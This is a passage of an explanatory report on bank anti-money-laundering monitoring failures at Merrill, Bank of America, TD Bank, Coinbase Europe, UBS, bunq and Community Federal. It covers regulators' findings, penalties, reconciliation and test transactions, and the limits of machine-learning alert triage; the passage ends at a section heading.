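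The SEC did not publish percentages, sample sizes or the number of missing reports, but it said the suspicious activity Merrill failed to report involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Some transfers had no apparent lawful purpose, some were for large round sums, and some cash transactions looked like structuring. Other transactions were in the accounts of people on whom a SAR had already been filed or whose activity had already been reviewed. As with U.S. Bank's 90-day rule, an earlier report did not guarantee that anyone would review the customer's later activity.

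A high yield in certain groups doesn't prove that 20 was the wrong threshold for all of them. Most groups below 20 may have been harmless, and a bank could reasonably have left those alone while still sending the high-yield groups to investigators, whatever their scores.

The comparison with higher-scoring groups is more damaging. If some groups scoring below 20 were more likely to lead to a SAR than groups scoring above it, the software was ranking them in the wrong order. Lowering the threshold would bring in the missed cases, but also many harmless groups with similar scores. Giving more points to the kinds of events that the samples had shown to be suspicious would usually be better.

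That kind of fault also weakens the excuse that a bank has too few investigators. Suppose a bank can investigate 1,000 cases a month, and 100 of them lead to a SAR. The weakest 300 cases produce 12 of those SARs, a yield of 4%. Samples from below the threshold have identified 300 groups of another kind with a yield of 30%. If investigators took those groups instead of the weakest 300 cases, they would lose 12 SARs and gain 90. The bank would still break the rules by leaving 12 reportable cases unexamined, but it would file 78 more SARs a month with the same staff.

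### Why the threshold stayed at 20

In its order, the SEC gave no reason for the delay and named no manager or committee responsible for the decision. Other findings suggest that staffing played a part. In December 2024 the OCC, the bank's main federal supervisor, found that the bank had failed to devote enough resources to case investigations. Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that the Treasury later concluded the bank had put revenue first while minimizing compliance resources. A lower threshold would have sent more cases to a team that already had too few investigators. That resembles what happened at U.S. Bank, though neither finding directly links the threshold to the shortage.

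The way the two companies shared the system may have contributed too. Merrill saw the test results and had the legal duty to report, but Event Processor was part of a program for the whole group. To change the threshold, Merrill's compliance staff would presumably have had to persuade the parent company.

Merrill had run into trouble with a bank's threshold before. After the 2009 merger with Bank of America, it began applying the $25,000 minimum that national banks may use for some suspected crimes instead of the $5,000 minimum for brokers. As a result, it failed to file about 1,500 SARs, according to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Merrill's mistake in that case was using the wrong threshold, whereas with Event Processor both companies kept a cutoff after tests showed that it missed cases.

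Staff may also have assumed that suspicious groups would eventually reach 20 as more events came in, though nothing in the SEC's order shows that anyone at Bank of America relied on this argument. U.S. Bank had used a similar one to justify ending its tests. The retirement rule would have undermined it anyway. An event that scored too low in April 2020 and stayed that way had retired by the summer of 2021, more than two years before the bank lowered the threshold.

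The test may also have become a routine. Bank of America could truthfully have told an examiner that it tested its threshold periodically, in line with the 2021 guidance, even though the results changed nothing.

The timing of the change suggests that outside pressure may have mattered more than the samples. In July 2023 the SEC sanctioned Merrill in an earlier case for failing to file SARs, its second such case in six years. When the OCC issued its order in December 2024, a bank spokesperson said the bank had been working closely with the agency on improvements "over the past year," The Wealth Advisor reported. By that account, the work began at about the time the bank lowered the threshold. The bank's own analysts had been reporting high yields for years by then.

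### When a sample gives a firm reason to suspect

The duty to report depends on what a firm knows or has reason to suspect, so a firm might argue that it cannot suspect a transaction nobody has examined.

The SEC answered this argument by concluding that, because of the sampling, Merrill knew, suspected or had reason to suspect that certain groups below 20 would lead to SARs if investigated. If a sample suggests that 30 out of 100 similar groups deserve a report, the firm doesn't know which 30, but it knows they exist and that an investigation would identify them. The SEC treated the failure to investigate as a willful violation of the reporting rules. Merrill settled, so no court has tested this reasoning in its case.

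The SEC's complaint was that the companies had the sampling results and did not act on them, though its reasoning could still discourage other firms from sampling. When it accepted the settlement, the SEC took into account that the companies had eventually lowered the threshold, reviewed old groups that had scored below it, and filed numerous late SARs. Merrill received a censure and a $7.5 million penalty, which is small for a firm of its size.

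A bank that avoids a test because it fears the result could also be legally liable. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America states that willful blindness, like recklessness, is enough for a "willful" violation in a civil case, even if the bank did not know it was breaking the law. The SEC's definition of "willful" requires only that a person with a duty "knows what he is doing."

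### The 2024 order

On December 23, 2024, a year after the bank lowered the threshold, the OCC issued a cease-and-desist order against the bank. The OCC found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for deciding when alerts should lead to a case investigation. It did not name Event Processor, the system that made those decisions, in these findings. It also criticized the bank's independent testing, internal audit, training and staffing. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no fine at that point, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024).

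Much of the order concerns what has to happen after a test. The bank must document how it sets and adjusts its thresholds, test them periodically, and have someone independent validate them along with the data and models. The validation must lead to a prompt written report to the board of directors covering:

- every instance in which a faulty threshold, rule, model or data feed kept potentially suspicious activity from further review;
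- what the bank has done or will do about it;
- the testing that confirms the correction worked.

If the bank had followed this procedure in 2020, its directors would have received a written account of the groups below 20 and would have had to approve a response or knowingly go without one. They might still have done nothing, but it is harder for a board to ignore a report addressed to it than for a compliance department to ignore another set of yields.

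The OCC also made it difficult for managers to soften bad news. The bank had to hire outside consultants to validate its monitoring systems and carry out a look-back, and the consultants had to send their reports, including drafts, directly to the OCC's examiner and the bank at the same time. If the bank rejected a look-back consultant's advice to file a SAR, the consultant's report had to list the case and the bank's reasons. At U.S. Bank, by contrast, a manager had removed references to the alert caps from a presentation before it reached the chief executive.

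The order refers the bank to the 2011 and 2021 documents on model risk for guidance on validation. The agencies have since replaced both, but the order's own requirements are binding, so Bank of America must still test its thresholds.

### The October 2026 penalties

On October 13, 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against the bank, from three parts of the department. FinCEN assessed $1.2 billion but credited the OCC's $750 million penalty toward that amount, as MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* explains. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, reached a separate settlement.

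| Agency | Penalty announced | What it adds to the total |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | $750 million | $750 million |
| FinCEN | $1.2 billion | $450 million |
| OFAC | $11.6 million | $11.6 million |
| Total | | About $1.21 billion |

The headline figure in the news report *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026) adds all three announced penalties, so it counts the OCC's $750 million twice.

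The OCC's penalty was the largest in its history, but it covered more than the thresholds. *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026) reproduces the agency's list of grounds, which also includes wire transfers that the bank sent with inaccurate information about the sender's name.

This time the bank admitted wrongdoing. In its settlement with FinCEN, which covers January 2018 to July 2025, it accepted the agency's statement of facts and admitted that it had "willfully" violated the Bank Secrecy Act, as FinCEN broadly defines that word. Specifically, it admitted that it had not maintained an adequate anti-money-laundering program, properly checked the accounts it held for foreign financial institutions, or filed required SARs.

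The bank reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). Over $1 billion of that involved the Treasury's priorities, such as Chinese money laundering networks and fraud. The $5 billion covers all of the bank's late reporting, so it doesn't measure the effect of the threshold. It probably also undercounts what the bank missed, because it leaves out transactions that nobody had yet identified. FinCEN is requiring the bank to work with a third party on a look-back to find those.

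### What the bank knew, and how it found out

The OCC's 2026 findings broadly match the SEC's account of Merrill. The bank had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators and had not corrected the problem, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a summary of the agency's announcement. The OCC also found that the officer in charge of the program and the staff lacked the necessary skills.

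Internal audit should have been the next safeguard, but the OCC concluded that it had failed to identify long-standing problems that examiners later found. If the threshold was among those problems, the regular sampling may have made it easier to overlook, because an auditor who asked whether the bank tested activity below the threshold would have learned that it did. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to compare several years of yields with the threshold and ask why the bank had never changed it.

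According to Akiva, the Treasury also found that the bank depended heavily on tips from outside, either questions from law enforcement or warnings from other institutions, to spot suspicious customers, though she gives no figure. Such tips are useful, but a bank that depends on them learns about a customer only after someone else has become suspicious, so its reports will often be late. A tip about a customer whose event group scored below 20 was also further evidence about the threshold, independent of the bank's own sampling.

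Bank of America has defended its record at each stage. After the Merrill order, it told Private Banker International that it maintained "rigorous anti-money laundering practices" and continually improved its systems. In August 2026, it warned investors that it might have to pay penalties (Kline, 2026, *Bank of America's new disclosure highlights compliance risk*). In October, it said it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems. Its spokesperson, Christa Robinson, added that the bank was "responsible for getting it right."

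The OCC saw less progress, finding that the bank had completed few of the significant steps needed for an effective program since agreeing to the 2024 order. The two accounts may partly describe different times, since the bank was describing its position in October 2026 and the OCC was explaining a penalty for earlier conduct. Even so, more than a year after the 2024 order, and more than two years after it lowered the threshold, the bank was still failing to pass on potentially suspicious activity. Either the new threshold was also too high for some groups, or the bank was losing cases at another step.

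The OCC also found that a systemic gap in monitoring had let the bank process potential trade-based money laundering, in which criminals move money by misstating the price, quantity or nature of traded goods. If those transactions never raised an event, no sample of the groups scoring below 20 would have included them.

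## TD Bank and Coinbase Europe: transactions that were never properly screened

U.S. Bank and Bank of America could at least sample activity that their software had scored or flagged and then set aside. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, left most of its transactions out of automated monitoring, so those transactions received no scores and produced no alerts.

### What TD Bank left out

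From about 2011, TD Bank's software did not monitor domestic ACH payments, most checks, transfers between accounts at the bank, or many other types of transaction. ACH (automated clearing house) is the network that carries most American payroll deposits and automatic bill payments.

TD Bank admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that it failed to monitor over 14.6 billion transactions, worth more than $18.3 trillion, between January 1, 2018, and April 12, 2024. That was 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value. The average unmonitored transaction was therefore worth about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000, so the bank tended to monitor larger payments. It did not necessarily miss 92% of its suspicious activity, because much ACH traffic is wages and utility bills, and prosecutors described the unmonitored transactions as a mix of lower and higher risk.

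A bank can reasonably decide to monitor some payments less, but TD Bank could not show that it had made that decision carefully. It installed its monitoring software in 2008 with the vendor's standard scenarios, or rules for detecting particular patterns, without considering whether they suited its products. The system lacked the transaction codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH payments. When a regulator found the gap, the bank replied that it had always considered these payments low risk, but FinCEN reports that the bank later found no documents explaining why it had excluded them. The bank had in fact raised its risk rating for domestic ACH to medium in 2012, largely because nobody was monitoring it. Employees proposed a scenario to close the gap, but an executive rejected it. Other employees tried again in 2019 and 2020.

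The bank also lost track of what it was monitoring. An internal assessment in 2017 correctly noted that there was "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic payments. Later assessments listed ACH as covered, although the software monitored only international ACH payments, a small part of the total. Nobody corrected the mistake because nobody tested which types of transaction the software screened.

### Forty scenarios and a flat budget

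TD Bank had about 40 scenarios for its US business. The U.S. Department of Justice found that from 2014 to late 2022 the bank added none, made no substantive changes to existing ones, and removed at least nine. FinCEN counted a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015, so the freeze may have started slightly later. The bank paused all scenario changes during a software upgrade that began in late 2016 and finished in December 2019, more than two years late. It then limited changes again while it moved to a new vendor.

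In April 2017 TD Bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and personal customers went on to move over $75 billion through it. In 2020 the bank added Zelle to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. These scenarios flagged a personal account only if it received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Zelle limited these customers to $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to use nearly the whole 30-day limit within five days to trigger an alert. In 2021 executives told the OCC that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was true but misleading.

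In 2011 the bank suspended several other scenarios designed to detect large cash deposits by businesses. It intended to adjust them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022, and two money laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in cash through the bank without triggering them.

When prosecutors announced the U.S. Bank settlement in February 2018, a senior compliance officer at TD Bank told colleagues that the bank tested below the threshold of every monitoring scenario. TD had effectively stopped this testing by then, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

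Budget limits were a large part of the explanation. Executives expected every department to keep its budget flat, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm." The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26% in that time. In 2021 managers described developing new scenarios in the old system as "regrettable spend" unless it was absolutely required. They also generally approved changes to the scenarios for high-risk countries only if the changes would not increase false alarms, so staff could remove a country that had become safer but not add one that had become more dangerous.

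### The warnings

The OCC told the bank in 2013 that it needed procedures for developing new scenarios. Internal auditors found in 2020 that it still had none. They also found that half the scenarios were overdue for a review, some by three years. A 2018 audit found that the bank was using an outdated list of high-risk countries. Consultants reported in 2018 that the bank took twice as long as the industry average to test its scenarios. They reported in 2019 that outdated settings were producing too many alerts, and in 2021 that the technology made it hard to add or change scenarios.

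Most of these warnings concerned the bank's existing scenarios. An auditor reviewing a list of scenarios can find that one is out of date, but the list won't show which payments no scenario covers. Some outside reviewers did find that the system did not adequately cover all transaction types. According to FinCEN, the bank's formal model validations in 2015 and 2017 dealt with how the bank adjusted its thresholds and whether its categories of criminal behavior were too broad.

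The bank discovered the full size of the gap almost by accident in 2023, when it mapped its transactions to prepare for its new software and compared what the old and new systems would monitor. Over a test period of five and a half months, the new system would cover about $1 trillion more in wire transfers. "WOW, there is a significant difference especially for monetary instruments and wires!" wrote a senior manager, using a term that includes checks. Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference over the next six months, and the bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. It did not tell its regulators or begin to fix the problem until a regulator found out.

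### What the gap cost

Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank, and unmonitored ACH payments and checks were not the main reason. The largest network, run by Da Ying Sze, brought in cash, sometimes over $1 million in a day, and gave branch employees gift cards. Staff could see what he was doing, and one store manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." The suspended cash-monitoring scenarios might have raised alerts, but the bank had other evidence and didn't act on it.

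A Ponzi scheme that ran through TD Bank from 2018 to 2023 shows the effect of the coverage gap more directly. Nearly half of the scheme's more than 3,000 suspicious transactions involved checks, which the bank was not properly monitoring. The bank began reporting the scheme only after law enforcement asked about it in 2021, and its early reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity.

In October 2024 TD Bank and its US parent pleaded guilty to criminal charges. JURIST's *TD Bank pleads guilty to violating anti-money laundering law* (2024) lists four penalties: $1.8 billion from the Justice Department, $1.3 billion from FinCEN, $450 million from the OCC and $123.5 million from the Federal Reserve. The penalties overlap, and FinCEN required the bank to pay only $757 million toward its $1.3 billion penalty. The total was more than $3 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty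 in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

The OCC (2024) also barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of September 2024, which may hurt it more than the fine. FinCEN ordered a look-back and, for the first time, an independent review of how a bank manages its monitoring data. It estimated that TD Bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The look-back report, due by April 2027, should give a better idea of what was in the unmonitored $18.3 trillion.

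### Coinbase Europe: five faulty rules

Coinbase Europe, an Irish company in the group that runs the Coinbase cryptocurrency exchange, sent all the affected transactions through its monitoring software, which screened them against 21 rules. Five of the rules did not work properly.

Those five compared the blockchain addresses in a transaction, which work somewhat like account numbers, with lists of addresses linked to high-risk activity such as ransomware or darknet markets. Three configuration faults stopped the rules from matching some of the listed addresses. RTÉ reported that Coinbase called the faults coding errors and gave the example of the rules overlooking addresses separated by special characters.

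The faults began in October 2020, and Coinbase Europe became subject to Irish monitoring law in April 2021. Over the following year, the faults affected 30,442,437 of its transactions, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025). These were worth about €176 billion and made up about 31% of the total for that period.

Coinbase Inc., the US sister company that ran the software, found the first fault in August 2021 and fixed it within about two weeks. An outside review of the model uncovered the other two in April 2022, and Coinbase Inc. fixed them that month. The repaired rules applied only to new transactions, so the company also had to screen the old ones again.

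| Step | Result | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Run the repaired rules on the affected transactions | 255,125 needed further analysis, of which 184,790 needed a full review | August 2022 |
| Review those transactions | About 93% done by March 2024 | March 2025 |
| Report suspicious ones to the Irish authorities | 2,708 reports, worth over €13 million in total | January 2025 |

The review did not begin until May 2023, nine months after the software had produced the list. Some reports reached the authorities more than three years after the transaction. The Central Bank of Ireland could not say whether any of the transactions involved a crime, but the reported suspicions included drug trafficking and child sexual abuse material.

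Coinbase Inc. first clearly told Coinbase Europe about the faults in a document it sent in February 2023. Coinbase Europe asked no questions about the document until May and informed the central bank only in November. Coinbase Europe had previously disclosed a backlog of alerts, which it blamed on rapid growth. The central bank considered a fault more serious than a backlog. Transactions in a backlog have already been flagged and are waiting for a reviewer, but the faulty rules had left suspicious transactions unflagged. The central bank increased the penalty by 5% for the late disclosure, and Coinbase Europe paid €21.5 million after a discount for settling.

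### UBS: a new system with an incomplete feed

In 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, the American brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS, $125 million for failing to monitor foreign-currency wires properly. It had fined the firm $14.5 million in 2018 for much the same thing. FinCEN's announcement cites over 50,000 wires, while its order cites more than 61,500, worth over $10.5 billion, between January 2019 and June 2023. The firm will pay the Treasury $62 million, since FinCEN credited $48 million in penalties from other regulators and may waive up to $15 million, according to Finance Magnates' *UBS Faces $125 Million FinCEN Penalty in Four-Regulator AML Case*.

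UBS had promised an automated system by mid-2019 and launched it in March 2021. But it connected the system to a partial feed of the day's foreign-currency wires instead of the complete end-of-day feed. Separately, payments staff changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD," and wires with the new label stopped reaching the system. When UBS checked one month of data in early 2022, it found that more than 5% of the wires had never entered the system. Roughly another 12% had arrived without some of the information about the other party to the payment.

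### Why validation and sampling can miss these gaps

UBS validated its new system and produced monthly reports on the model's performance, but none of the reports identified a problem. According to FinCEN, this was because no team was responsible for tracing the data back to its source. If 1,000 wires take place and 950 reach the software, a validator who starts with the 950 may correctly conclude that the model handles them all well, without noticing that 50 are missing.

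Sampling the software's rejects has the same weakness. A sample drawn from payment records avoids this weakness but may still be too small to reveal a fault that affects few suspicious transactions. At Coinbase Europe, re-screening led to about one report for every 11,000 affected transactions. If each report concerned one transaction, a random sample of 3,000 from the 30 million affected would have had about a 77% chance of missing every reported transaction.

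Validation revealed two of the three faults at Coinbase, but only after they had existed for over 17 months. In both cases, the transactions had reached the software but the rules misread them, which a reviewer can discover by testing the model. To find data that never reached the software, a validator has to start outside the model.

### Listing and counting everything

A bank first needs an inventory of every product and transaction type it handles. For each one, the inventory should show which system records it, how it reaches the monitoring software, and which rules apply to it. If the bank deliberately leaves something out of monitoring, it should record the reason and a date for reconsidering the decision. TD Bank's staff filled in annual assessments that resembled such an inventory, but they didn't check the data.

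In this check, called reconciliation, staff compare the transactions in the source system with those the software received and screened. The table shows one day at an invented bank.

| Payment type | In the payment records | Received by the software | Screened by a suitable rule, with complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Domestic wires | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
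| Foreign-currency wires | 1,000 | 950 | 830 |
| Checks | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 99,950 | 39,830 |

All 50 missing transactions are foreign-currency wires. If they are worth about $170,000 each, the average in the UBS case, $8.5 million went unmonitored in a day. A manager who compared only the first two totals would probably not investigate, because 99.95% of transactions had arrived. Another 120 wires arrived without the other party's details, so a rule that looks for risky counterparties can't work on them. The checks all arrived, but no rule applies to them. Overall, the software is properly screening about 40% of the bank's transactions.

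Totals can match even when transactions are missing. If 50 of 1,000 wires go missing and the software loads 50 others twice, it will still show 1,000. Staff therefore need to match individual transactions by a unique reference number. UBS had no such number to link its wires to the other party's details. Staff should also compare the total value, since a payment can arrive with the wrong amount.

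The count from the source has to be independent of the feed. If UBS staff had counted only wires labeled "FX RECEIVED," the relabeled wires would have been missing from both counts, and the counts would have matched. Some differences will be harmless, such as when a payment made just before midnight reaches the software the next day. The bank can allow for these by checking that each difference is resolved within a day or two. It also needs an exception queue, a list of records that the software could not process, so that staff can repair and resubmit them. UBS had no such queue until December 2022.

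### Sending test items through

Planted test transactions could have caught the Coinbase faults. For example, Coinbase could have added one of its own addresses to the high-risk list, in each format its systems used, and then sent small payments to it. Reconciliation would not have caught the faults, because every transaction reached the monitoring system, where five rules failed to recognize some of the addresses.

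Each rule needs its own test. Sixteen of Coinbase's 21 rules worked, so a tester who tried one at random would have had about a three in four chance of picking a working rule and wrongly concluding that they all worked. The tests also have to resemble what customers can do. At TD Bank, a test using an ordinary series of Zelle payments within the service's limits would have raised no alert, which would have shown staff that the wire scenarios didn't suit Zelle. A $50,000 test payment might have triggered an alert, but no personal customer could have sent a payment that large through Zelle.

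## bunq and Community Federal: machine learning and automatic closing of alerts

TD Bank and UBS missed cases because the transactions never triggered alerts. A bank can also miss a case after its software has flagged it, if an investigator or a triage layer closes the alert too easily. Supervisors found that staff at bunq, a Dutch online bank, closed alerts for weak or mistaken reasons, and that software at Community Federal Savings Bank in New York closed alerts that people should have reviewed.

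### bunq's "regular user"

Banks usually ask new customers what they plan to use an account for. bunq instead assigned new personal customers a "regular user profile," which it had built from customer data with the help of AI. *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, a note by the law firm Allen & Overy, lists some of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. bunq assumed that most customers would fit the profile and asked questions when someone's behavior didn't.

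In 2019, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, ordered bunq to change its methods. (It is unrelated to the Norwegian bank DNB.) According to the law firm Bird & Bird, DNB objected that bunq assumed the purpose of an account and only checked that assumption later, through monitoring. DNB also argued that a bank that gives all its personal customers the same profile can't tell which payments are unusual for each one.

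bunq thought the traditional method was worse. In a letter to customers, bunq (2022) complained that other banks' questionnaires boiled down to asking people, "Are you a fraudster?" That's a reasonable complaint, since a money launderer will lie on the form. But the lie can still be useful. If a customer says she expects to receive €3,000 a month and then receives €90,000, the bank has something to compare her payments with.

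The dispute reached the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, which ruled on October 18, 2022. It found that the law sets out what a bank must be able to do but not how the bank must do it, so a profile based on a reasoned assumption could be acceptable. It also found that DNB had not proved its case against bunq's transaction monitoring. DNB had wanted bunq to have its improvements externally validated, but the tribunal decided this was not necessary to end the violations DNB had proved.

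bunq did not properly investigate where some customers' money came from or who ultimately owned some business customers. It also broke the rules on politically exposed persons, people whose public positions make corruption a greater risk.

bunq told its customers that the court had "ruled firmly in favor of our technology-driven philosophy." DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) emphasized the violations that the tribunal had upheld, while acknowledging that it had not sufficiently substantiated others. Both were right about part of the ruling. The tribunal had accepted that a bank may use data analysis instead of a questionnaire, but it had not measured how many suspicious customers bunq's software caught or missed.

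### What the 2025 fine concerned

In May 2025, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failings between January 2021 and May 2022, according to DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025). DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), a reply to bunq's objections, says that DNB looked at customer files to see whether the bank had achieved what the law required. Partly because of the tribunal's ruling, DNB did not comment this time on how bunq had designed its monitoring. It also did not assess how well bunq's combination of fixed rules and machine learning worked.

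DNB reviewed 36 files and found 24 of them inadequate. It based the fine on four, all for customers bunq had classified as high risk. One customer was a flower and plant trader that received large sums from Russia and Belarus. bunq had expected the company to move between €20,000 and €40,000 a month, but the amounts were many times higher. The software raised a very large number of alerts, yet bunq reported none of the company's transactions during the period DNB examined.

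The software never raised an alert about another customer, who was young and had a striking pattern of payments. In two of the files, including the flower trader's, it had flagged some payments but not other similar-looking ones. Some of the payments it flagged were much smaller than the ones it missed.

bunq replied that no monitoring system is watertight and that a bank can reduce missed cases only by accepting more false alarms. This is true if all the bank does is move the threshold of an existing model. A better model can reduce both. bunq also argued that the law did not require it to keep checking why certain transactions had not raised an alert.

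DNB accepted that a filter will miss some cases. But it expected investigators who open an alert to look at the customer as a whole, which would let them notice similar payments that the software had not flagged. The bank could then review those payments and improve the filter. This takes little extra work, because the investigator already has the file open. But it would not have helped with the young customer, because there was no alert to open.

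Most of the dispute was about alerts that people had closed. In June 2025, bunq explained for the first time that its staff reviewed some alerts in batches and did not record a decision for every alert in a batch. It said that staff had still reviewed every alert and that they chose from a list of standard reasons to keep their decisions consistent. Once bunq had approved one of the flower trader's business partners, it approved later payments involving that partner more quickly.

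DNB was not persuaded. It found one batch of alerts in which none was explained and another that mixed a credit card payment with apparently unrelated transfers. It could not match the alert numbers in bunq's new records to those it had received during the examination. Many alerts from early 2021 still lacked a customer's answer in mid-2022. bunq's staff had filed a report with the Dutch authorities on one round-sum payment but not on another involving the same counterparty, and DNB could find no reason for the difference.

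Some of the recorded reasons were wrong. Staff explained several incoming payments by writing that the customer used the account for "regular business expenses," although expenses are outgoing payments. Another note read, "concurring with previous findings; no deviations identified; cleared." DNB pointed out that a bank can rely on an earlier investigation only if it can show that someone did it properly.

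bunq argued that a missing note does not prove that nobody looked, which is fair. But someone reading the file later can't distinguish a careful review without notes from no review at all, and DNB held that bunq had to bear the consequences of its poor records.

### A supervisor with its own filter

bunq also objected to how DNB had chosen the files. For personal customers, DNB had used an isolation forest, a machine-learning method that finds unusual records by measuring how easily random divisions of the data separate them from the rest. It took into account countries, payment volumes, the customer's age relative to those volumes, and the numbers of alerts and reports.

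bunq warned of bias, missing context and the difficulty of seeing inside a "black box." It had spent years defending its own use of machine learning, but the objection deserves an answer. DNB replied that its staff made the final selection and that being unusual said nothing about whether a file was good or bad. It used the model at other institutions too.

DNB deliberately looked for customers with higher risks. That is a reasonable way to find violations, because the law requires proper monitoring of every customer, and a supervisor doesn't need a representative sample to show that a bank failed with four of them. But it can't show how common the failures were. Two-thirds of the files DNB reviewed were inadequate, and the rate among all bunq customers could be much lower. bunq noted that eight of the ten more recent files had met the standard.

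bunq also says that DNB promised in a September 2023 telephone call not to take action over earlier events. DNB denies this. DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed the following month, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). DNB had reduced the fine slightly because bunq had completed an improvement program by the end of 2024.

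### How a model learns to close alerts

bunq said its staff had to deal with thousands of files and alerts, and that DNB expected an unrealistic level of detail. One response to such a workload is to let software handle part of it.

A bank that wants a machine-learning triage layer starts with its past alerts. For each one, it collects what it knew at the time, such as the amounts, the rule that raised the alert, the customer's business and any earlier alerts. It adds the investigator's decision to close the alert or file a report. The bank then trains a model, often a combination of many small decision trees, to distinguish closed alerts from reported ones. The model scores each new alert, and the bank may convert the score into an estimated probability that an investigator would report it.

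Suppose the restaurant owner's deposits raise an alert. If investigators closed 98 of the last 100 alerts about restaurants that deposit cash, the model will probably give hers a low score. That's sensible if the investigators checked each restaurant's sales, but if they hurriedly chose "regular business income" from a list, the model has learned from decisions made without that check.

The bank can use the score in three ways:

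- It can rank the alerts, so that investigators start with the highest scores. This loses nothing if they eventually read the whole list. If they never reach the bottom, the ranking works like an alert cap.
- It can delay low-scoring alerts until more information arrives. The bank needs a deadline for these, or an alert can wait until it no longer matters, as the low-scoring events at Bank of America did.
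- It can close low-scoring alerts automatically, so that no one reads them unless the bank samples them later.

Automatic closing also affects the next version of the model. If software closes 9,000 of 10,000 alerts and the bank treats those closures as proof that the alerts were harmless, nine-tenths of the new training labels will be the old model's predictions. The new model will then appear to match real outcomes when it is mostly matching those predictions. The bank can avoid this by having people review a random sample of the closed alerts and by training the model only on human decisions, weighted to correct for the sampling.

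### What the published results measure

Ahmad Naser Eddin and colleagues tested this kind of triage in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graph Features*, published in 2021. They placed a model behind a bank's existing rules and gave it information about each customer and the network of transfers around them. On real banking data, the model removed 80% of the false alarms while keeping over 90% of the alerts that deserved attention. These are a vendor's figures, since several of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells software for detecting financial crime.

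Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 400 deserve a report (4%, about the rate that large US banks reported). With the performance that Eddin and colleagues found, investigators would receive 1,920 false alarms and about 360 alerts that deserve a report. Their workload would fall by 77%, but the bank would miss up to 40 cases that its rules had caught. It would also still miss any case that the rules had never flagged, because the model only processes alerts. The "over 90%" recall therefore applies only to the triage step. If the rules catch 40% of all cases, the bank's overall recall falls to about 36%.

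Google Cloud reported larger gains in 2023, when it launched a product that scores customers directly instead of sorting the alerts from a bank's rules. It said that the British bank HSBC had found two to four times as much suspicious activity with about 60% fewer alerts, though these are also a vendor's figures. Because the software examines customers whom the old rules did not flag, it can find some of the cases those rules missed. But a bank that finds twice as many cases as before still doesn't know how many it is missing. If the old system caught 10% of them, the new one might catch 20%.

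The Norwegian study by Jullum and colleagues, described earlier, falls between these two designs because its training data went beyond the alerts. A model that keeps 95% of the good alerts may find fewer criminals than one that keeps 88% of them and also searches everything else. A bank choosing a product should therefore ask which items each vendor counted before it compares percentages.

### Community Federal's automatic closures

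Community Federal Savings Bank, in the Woodhaven area of Queens, processes payments for financial technology companies. Its partners include the money transfer company Wise and the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. Its payment business had grown substantially since 2020 relative to the bank's size, and much of the activity crossed borders.

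The OCC signed a consent order with the bank on April 24, 2026, and announced it on May 21 (OCC, 2026). The order describes two filters in sequence. The first raised alerts using thresholds that the bank had not adequately adjusted to the growth and risks of the payment business. The second was an "automated alert triage system" whose faulty logic, data and methodology led it to close alerts that should have gone to someone for further review. The OCC found that the system had therefore automatically closed "a very high percentage" of the alerts it received.

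The order does not call the system AI or explain how it worked, so the system may have used machine learning or only fixed rules. The OCC did not give a percentage or say how many reports the bank had failed to file. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order imposed no fine.

A high closure rate alone would not prove that anything was wrong. In the example with 10,000 alerts and 400 real cases, a perfect system would close 96% of the alerts. But a system can close a similar share, be right almost every time and still miss many real cases. Suppose it closes 9,000 alerts and 99% of those closures are correct. The other 1% are 90 real cases, more than a fifth of the 400. The remaining 1,000 alerts contain 310 real cases. Investigators who used to find one real case in every 25 alerts now find almost one in every three, so they may think the software is excellent.

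The bank could discover the problem by reviewing a random sample of the closed alerts. By the rule of three, if 1% of the closures are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. This is far easier than searching all the bank's payments for missed cases, because the software has already listed the 9,000 alerts and the first filter has marked them as unusual. In its findings, the OCC doesn't say whether Community Federal took such samples, but it does say that the bank's internal auditor left high-risk areas out of the audit and failed to identify weaknesses in the program.

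### What Community Federal must do

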